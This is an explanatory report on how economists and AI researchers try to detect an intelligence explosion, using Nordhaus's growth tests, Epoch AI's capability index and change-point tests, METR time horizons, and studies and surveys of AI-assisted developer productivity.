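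Garfinkel thought a different history was at least as plausible, with long periods of roughly steady growth separated by a few jumps, such as the arrivals of farming and industry. The average growth rate rises over the centuries in both histories, but they lead to different forecasts. If one feedback loop has driven growth all along, the acceleration might resume when AI systems start producing ideas in place of people. If each jump had its own cause, the dates of earlier jumps are little help in predicting the next one.

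The long series establish that growth sometimes speeds up greatly, so steady growth is not a law of nature. Population data since 1800 show this without relying on guesses about ancient populations. No date predicted by fitting a curve to these series is as reliable, because the curve can't show when the process behind it will change.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who had shown how badly price indexes missed the falling price of light, took a different approach. He didn't extrapolate a curve but asked what else would have to change in an economy heading for explosive growth, and then looked for those changes in American data. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a draft of a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, considers an economy that makes its output from labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. Output grows at the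 rate

α(a + k) + (1 − α)n

where a is the growth in the productivity of capital, k the growth in its quantity, n the growth of labour, and α the share of income that goes to capital. Everything depends on whether capital can easily replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, α rises towards 1 as computers improve, and labour stops holding growth back. Output then consists of information capital producing more information capital. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes a weak link and better computers eventually stop mattering.

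In one of Nordhaus's simulations, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Growth keeps rising but never becomes infinite, so Nordhaus dates the Singularity to when growth passes 20 per cent a year. Capital improves at a constant rate throughout, so passing his tests would not show that AI was improving AI.

The table lists his six tests on the production side of the economy and what the Stanford Digital Economy Lab later did with each.

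| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to estimate |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Negative | Dropped: direction unclear |
| Information makes up more of all capital | Positive | One strong, two mild |
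| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped: no regular data |

The most important test is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, and the estimates are too close to 1 to tell. Productivity growth should have been rising, but it peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2014. The ratio of capital to output should also have been rising, but it had drifted down since 1960.

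Nordhaus's test for missing productivity addresses the argument, made by Google's chief economist Hal Varian and others, that official figures overlook much of what Silicon Valley produces. If computers had improved more than the statistics recorded, other industries that used them would seem to get unusually large gains from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this up to 2014.

Two of the six tests were weakly positive. Capital's share of income had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when the share reaches 80 per cent, which at the recent pace would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital was also becoming a larger part of all capital, but it would take more than a century to dominate. In a separate test of consumer spending, goods with rapidly falling prices took a slightly smaller share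 of budgets, which slows growth by about 0.1 per cent a year.

These dates come from extending straight lines, which is an odd way to forecast an acceleration, and Nordhaus himself calls such projections primitive. A commenter in *are we approaching the singularity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data and a more opinionated model than Roodman's. That is fair, but statisticians collected the short series at the time, so the tests don't depend on guesses about economic output as far back as 5000 BC.

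Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds nine others, including interest rates, energy use and capital's share of income along whole supply chains. The researchers fit a trend to each indicator up to 2019, then simulate how the indicator might have moved afterwards if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A value above 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a takeoff, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence.

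In June 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, three gave mild evidence and seven were neutral. The strong ones were capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business assets. One of the mild ones was electricity generation, which had grown slightly faster than usual. The growth rates of output, labour productivity and total productivity were neutral, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

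Five of the twelve indicators are positive, but chance alone would produce two or three if nothing had changed and the indicators were independent. Three of the five also overlap, since they measure information capital in different ways. And because the simulations hold each indicator near its 2010 level, a trend that was already rising before modern AI can count as strong evidence just by continuing. Both strong indicators are continuing trends of this kind.

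Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output as the Singularity approached, while the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks the ratio of capital to output could eventually fall, because each unit of capital would produce more. The Stanford researchers chose direct measures of economic impact over earlier but more speculative signs, so their tracker could stay mostly neutral through the first years of an explosion confined to AI research.

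## Evidence from capability tests: finding an acceleration in AI progress

Researchers can test AI systems directly rather than wait for national statistics to change. Test scores have already shown that the best models began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024. Researchers took about two years to establish this, and they still can't tell whether the pace increased once and then held steady or has kept increasing since.

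### One scale for many tests

Any single benchmark covers only a short stretch of AI progress, because weaker models all score close to zero on a hard benchmark and stronger models all score close to 100 per cent on an easy one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one long scale. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its staff took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

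The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. It assumes that the model's score on the benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and α determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

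Researchers can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests. Suppose α is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. Model A scores 73 per cent on the easy benchmark, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 27 per cent on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty. Model C takes both. It scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark, which puts it 2 units above, and 50 per cent on the hard one, which puts it level. The hard benchmark is therefore 2 units harder than the easy one, so B is 1 unit above the easy benchmark and as capable as A.

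Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues found the values that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models. The calculation ignores release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time. The best models' capability still rose in a fairly straight line.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. It could have chosen 0 and 1 instead, so GPT-5's score doesn't mean it is 15 per cent more capable. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so researchers track the slope in points a year instead of a percentage growth rate.

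Hutter's problem with chess scores applies here too, because spacing the scale differently could bend the line. One check is to compare the scale with a measure that has a natural unit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which by this conversion multiplies the horizon by 7.6 a year and doubles it about every four months. A constant slope on the scale therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and an explosion would appear as a slope that keeps getting steeper.

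The choice of benchmarks implicitly weights the results, but it had a limited effect on the overall trend. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the slope usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. They also checked whether companies were training their models to do well on the benchmarks whose results they publish. Models scored 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

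### The break in April 2024

In a change-point test, researchers check whether two slopes describe a trend better than one. They fit the line

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ)

where y is the score and t is time. The slope is b until the date τ and b + c afterwards. A computer tries thousands of dates for τ and keeps the one with the smallest squared errors. The bent line can never fit worse than a straight one, because c can always be zero, so researchers penalise it for the two extra numbers it uses.

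Epoch AI applied this test to 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. The best-fitting break date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.34 to 15.46 points a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that bending the line reduced the squared error by about 40 per cent. That outweighed the penalty under two standard rules, one favouring the bent line by 13.5 to 1 and the stricter one by 5.7 to 1. The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90 per cent intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

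Epoch AI connects the break with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, after that interval ended. The test may explain the mismatch, because it forces the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, the new line would start above the old one, and the two would meet only at an earlier date, when the new line is extended backwards. With slopes that differ by 7.1 points a year, a jump of 3 points would move the apparent break back by five months, from September to April. The record did rise by about 4 points on the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, though some of that was ordinary progress since May.

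### Three measures that sped up and one that did not

Curves other than a bent line can also describe an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures of progress. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning code.

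A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data and scored it on how well it predicted later results, mainly those from the next six months. It then added one more observation to the earlier data and repeated the process.

Progress on three of the measures clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described progress best across all three. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. However, some curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well for each measure.

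If the separate lines are right, a new way of building models made progress faster but still steady, and another acceleration would need another cause. If one of the steepening curves is right, progress is still accelerating. Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate from the data it had in April 2026.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not recently focused on training models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

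The three positive results overlap. The mathematics index draws on FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which also feed into the ECI. All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. These subjects therefore suit reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

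The scores also reflect both better algorithms and more computing power. Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two by estimating the effect of computing power from models in the same family, which share a training method but differ in computing power, and attributing the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. But the figure is fourfold with Meta's Llama 2 models and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. With errors this large, observers monitoring algorithmic efficiency, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would struggle to notice if its growth rate doubled.

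### A finite date from a count of papers

Cam Pedersen went looking for a finite-time singularity in AI data and found one only in a count of research papers. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from early 2026, Pedersen fitted the curve k/(T − t) + c to five series:

- scores on MMLU, a benchmark for language models
- the number of tokens a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
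- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot
- the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour

This curve gets closer to a straight line as T moves further away, so if a series doesn't bend upwards, the fit keeps improving as T gets later. That happened with four of the series. Only the count of papers gave a finite date, in 2034. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerated.

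The data don't support the claim about machines. MMLU scores can't go above 100 per cent, so they flatten as models approach the limit. Pedersen also took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. The Copilot series has only two points, too few to show a change in the rate of growth. Progress could therefore have accelerated without any of these series curving upwards, and Epoch AI did find an acceleration on measures less constrained by a maximum score.

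The date for the papers is no more secure, because fitting a hyperbola to ordinary exponential growth would also produce a date. If a count grows at a constant rate g, the hyperbola that best matches its bend reaches infinity roughly 2/g years after the middle of the data, or about six years for a count that doubles every two years. Each new year of data would move the date further into the future, as Kelly said always happens with the singularity. Pedersen compared the hyperbola only with a straight line, so the fit can't show that the count grew faster than exponentially.

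### How soon a test could detect an acceleration

Suppose the record score has been rising by 15 points a year and that rate doubles. After three months, the record will be 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 points above the old trend. If scores typically vary by 2 points around the trend, a single model would score that high by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten new models would do so about a quarter of the time. A careful observer would therefore wait for another high score before announcing an acceleration.

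Smaller accelerations take much longer to detect. The table shows how far above the old trend the record would be after each of three changes in slope, the last of which is Epoch AI's estimate for 2024.

| Months since the change | From 15 to 30 points a year | From 15 to 18 | From 8.34 to 15.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 15 | 3 | 7.1 |

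If the slope rises by a fifth, scores take 15 months to get as far above the old trend as they would in three months if the slope doubled. An explosion that builds up gradually could therefore be well under way before it showed in the scores.

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly their method would detect an acceleration in AI progress. In each simulation, growth in models' true capability became two, four or eight times as fast on a known date, while benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. The researchers scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0 or 100 per cent. They then fitted a line with one bend, without using the true date, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was large enough compared with the slope before it.

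With moderate random variation, the researchers detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when every model sped up, but took longer when only a quarter did. Random variation mattered most, and raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long. The researchers were surprised that the size of the acceleration made little difference. This may be because faster models outgrow the benchmarks sooner, and it is hard to tell how good a model is from a near-perfect score.

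This speed came with many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories with no acceleration, their method reported one 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the conditions. If an acceleration really happened in one period out of ten and the method caught 90 per cent of them, it would raise 90 true alarms and 342 false ones over 1,000 periods, so only about one alarm in five would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

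Applied to real scores, the same method found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. This is just below the threshold of a twofold increase, so the method would not have flagged the best-documented acceleration in AI progress so far.

People took far longer to establish the 2024 change than the simulations would suggest. In March 2025, almost a year after the break, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR reported a possible acceleration in time horizons. Ho and colleagues published their result in December 2025, and Epoch AI's comparison of four measures followed in April 2026, two years after the break. Part of the delay arose because new ECI records are infrequent. Only 17 models set one in the four years that Epoch AI studied, or about one every three months. If an explosion took only a few years, as Forethought thinks it could, a two-year delay would use up much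 of the time available for a response.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and included a change-point test in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores. For the test, Anthropic fitted two lines to the scores of its models that had set new records, then divided the later slope by the earlier one.

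The ratio depended heavily on where Anthropic placed the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on Substack, gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios.

| Model at the break | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

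Opus 4.6 was the last model before Mythos Preview, so the later line in the second row depends on a single new result. Its slope is roughly the size of the jump divided by the time since the previous release. The Substack author read Anthropic's graph as showing a rise of about 8 points in two months, or 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the rate would have been 24 points a year. The highest ratio therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's release schedule.

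The score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview. Under the ECI formula, a rise from 95 to 97 per cent on a benchmark represents almost seven times as much capability as a rise from 50 to 52 per cent, so small errors near the top of a test can change a model's ECI score considerably. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue, and attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

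Later models suggest it did not. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored about 1 point above the old trend. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it, according to Anthropic figures quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. This is weak evidence on its own, because leaked information suggests that Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of models than the Opus line, and Opus 4.7 came too soon to benefit much from Mythos Preview's help.

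The next few months provided better evidence. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did not surpass Mythos Preview. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. In August, Anthropic described an internal model that was somewhat better than Mythos 5, but without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that disclosure, puts the model's lead over Mythos 5 at 1.5 points, which is about a month of progress at the old rate but only eight days at 67.4 points a year. The blogger suspects that the score understates the model's ability, because Anthropic may not have trained it in a wide range of skills. Progress had not stopped, since in September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that these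 models had advanced the frontier.

The public index shows no second break either. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, lists a score of 167, which is 17 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, almost the same slope as after April 2024. These scores support the Substack author's view that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, because they fit a large jump by one company better than a lasting change in the pace of the whole field.

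A general index can still hide a jump in one area. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which turn a software flaw into a working attack. A government worried about hacking would learn more from that index than from the general one.

### The ceiling on METR's time horizon

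METR's time horizon has a unit that anyone can understand. METR measures how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. It fits a curve to the model's success rate and finds the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A simple version of this curve is

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can hand the model two hours of work and rely on the result.

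The table gives some of METR's estimates from before it revised its tasks in January 2026, as Epoch AI published them.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 12 to 41 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes to 4 hours 31 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |

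Epoch AI's change-point test on these horizons put the break in October 2024, after which growth was about 40 per cent faster. That date fits the arrival of reasoning models better than April does, though the acceleration is smaller than in the ECI.

The upper limit for GPT-5 is about twice the estimate, and for Opus 4.5 it is more than four times the estimate. Uncertainty grows like this when a model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the set. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours, and a model succeeds at eight out of ten of them. If β is 1, its estimated horizon is 64 hours. With nine successes, the estimate is 144 hours if β is 1, but only 69 hours if β is 1.5. METR would be extrapolating to tasks much longer than any it had tested.

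METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had estimated 87 hours. It started from a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and converted the jump in Anthropic's index into doublings of the horizon. METR's result is compatible with both 20 hours and 87. In June, METR did not consider its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust either, so time horizon measurements could neither confirm nor rule out a further acceleration in 2026.

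METR can raise the test's ceiling by adding longer tasks, but it then has to measure how long they take skilled people. Timing a month-long task takes at least a month, and one attempt is a poor guide to the average. If the horizon doubles every four months, adding tasks four times as long keeps the test useful for another eight months. If it doubles every month, the same addition keeps the test useful for only two months, at least one of which is needed to time a month-long task.

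## Evidence from experiments and surveys: how much AI speeds up research

Test scores measure what AI systems can do by themselves, but not how much those systems speed up the people building the next ones. Researchers call this speedup uplift, and the word has two meanings. Worker uplift is how much faster people work with AI than without it, and field uplift is how much faster the whole field advances. An intelligence explosion requires field uplift, but experiments and surveys mostly measure worker uplift. Even worker uplift is hard to measure, because people misjudge their own speed and many no longer want to work without AI for a comparison.

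### Timing developers with and without AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial run at METR with 16 programmers and 246 real tasks. The programmers worked on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed for each task. Because the programmers had already listed their tasks, access to AI couldn't affect which ones they chose.

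Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the times they later logged (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged how much AI changed those times, because someone who does a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it.

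The slowdown is a narrow result that doesn't rule out large gains on new projects or with better tools. Its confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent, and the tools date from early 2025. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI, whose suggestions the developers accepted less than 44 per cent of the time. The gap between the speed-up developers believed they had and the measured slowdown is more worrying for anyone who hopes to track an intelligence explosion by asking the people inside it.

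### How the control group disappeared

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18 per cent, with an interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. It cut the new developers' time by 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but it considered these figures unreliable and began redesigning the study.

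The problem was the control group, which consisted of the tasks that developers did without AI. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks from the study. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

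Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, five of them take 2 hours each and the other five take 9. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45 per cent. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up most out of the experiment, the remaining six take 60 hours by hand and 47 with AI, so the measured saving is only 22 per cent. The experiment still assigns tasks at random to be done with or without AI, but those tasks are no longer typical of the developer's work. Recruiting more developers who behave in the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

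METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and trials that assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last option would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but it would make recruiting even harder, since volunteers would risk losing AI altogether. The speedup becomes harder to measure as it grows, because METR, like Hutter's insiders, needs a reference that doesn't speed up. Here that reference is skilled people working without AI, who are becoming harder to find.

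### What people say about their own work

In early 2026, METR (2026) used a survey, which doesn't need a control group, to ask 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

AI can increase the speed of work and its value by different amounts because it changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on experiments. She now spends 36 hours on experiments, at the same speed as before, and 4 hours using AI to build charts that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI, this work would have taken 76 hours, so she is working 1.9 times as fast. But if an hour of making charts by hand produces only a tenth as much value as an hour of experiments,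 the value of her week hasn't changed.

The respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Those are rises of about 54 and then 25 per cent, so they weren't forecasting an accelerating gain. There are also reasons to doubt the estimates themselves. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gain in value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may have given it too much weight.

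Logs of AI use have a similar weakness, because they cover only the tasks that people chose to give to the AI. In an exploratory analysis of transcripts from seven technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that they finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with the coding agent Claude Code. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain because of this selection.

Surveys already influence judgements about safety. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of its entry-level researchers. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised how Anthropic ran and used the survey. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level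 researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have answered "unlikely", and the survey would have seemed unanimously reassuring.

Five employees did not tick it at first. Anthropic contacted them, and four then agreed that the model fell short, while the fifth never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that following up only the more worrying answers can bias the result. The wording may also have biased it, since one label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that the employees were calibrated, that is, that things they call 40 per cent likely happen about 40 per cent of the time.

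METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and the model's months in public use. It also objected that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because AI could greatly accelerate progress well before it automates every part of research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review.

The developers in the 2025 trial overstated how much AI helped them, while Anthropic's wording may have led its staff to understate what the model could do. Dividing every survey answer by the same number therefore can't correct the results.

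Opinions also vary with where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had seen progress overturn earlier objections. Sceptics replied that companies have a motive to impress investors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk, so the interviews can't establish who is right, but a survey of one company's staff will probably partly reflect that company's culture.

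Three of the researchers named a rise in productivity as a milestone to watch for, and one suggested a tenfold gain for AI researchers. A forecaster among them objected to any such threshold because "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion people fear. This helps explain why there is no agreed definition of when an intelligence explosion begins.

### More code, but few extra products

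Counting what people produce avoids relying on their impressions, but the result depends on what is counted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the main version.

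By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records and with colleagues in the same month to remove company-wide trends. This reduced their main estimate of AI's effect to 1.46 times. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only 14 and 18 per cent. Neither figure was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, though these methods probably understate a gain that grows as people use AI more. The company did not assign AI at random, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

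The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent as AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure misses faults that take longer to appear. The gain was 44 per cent in newer code and a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older code, which fits Becker and colleagues' view that AI helps less in large, mature projects.

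*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured later stages of the work, closer to the customer. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

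| What they counted | Output with AI (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

The measured gain is seventeenfold in lines of code but 30 per cent in releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen but their total use had not. They attribute the pattern to weak links, since people still have to review, test and launch what AI helps to write. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which makes the human steps an even tighter bottleneck than in the earlier examples, where the elasticity was 0.5.

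The table somewhat exaggerates the drop from commits to releases. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for MIT Sloan, that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rise to 2.4 times rather than 2.8, while the figure for releases stays at 1.3. Each release may also contain more than it used to, which a count of releases would miss.

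The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to output. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, but that this has raised programmers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

None of these studies measures AI research. Demirer and colleagues could not observe most of the software that companies build for their own use, which accounts for much of AI developers' work. For those developers, the equivalent of a release is a better model, and lines of code measure that only very indirectly.

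### Agents with a research question of their own

Research also involves deciding what to try and when to give up. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

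They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for AI models. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

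Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors, who study AI agents professionally, to predict the outcome. The median respondent gave a 30 per cent chance that the agents would produce a paper worth at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about how agents might fail expected them to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents did not.

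Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already chosen their own approach to each question. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but companies have since released stronger models, which could do better. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much AI progress comes from steady improvement against a clear target, at which agents already do well, rather than from open-ended research. If most of it does, agents could speed up progress a great deal even if they remain poor at open-ended research.

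### From faster workers to faster progress

Even if AI doubled every researcher's speed, AI progress wouldn't be twice as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments that need scarce computing power, and some progress comes simply from training larger models. Ryan Greenblatt tries to quantify this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's report of a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. METR says that figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people.

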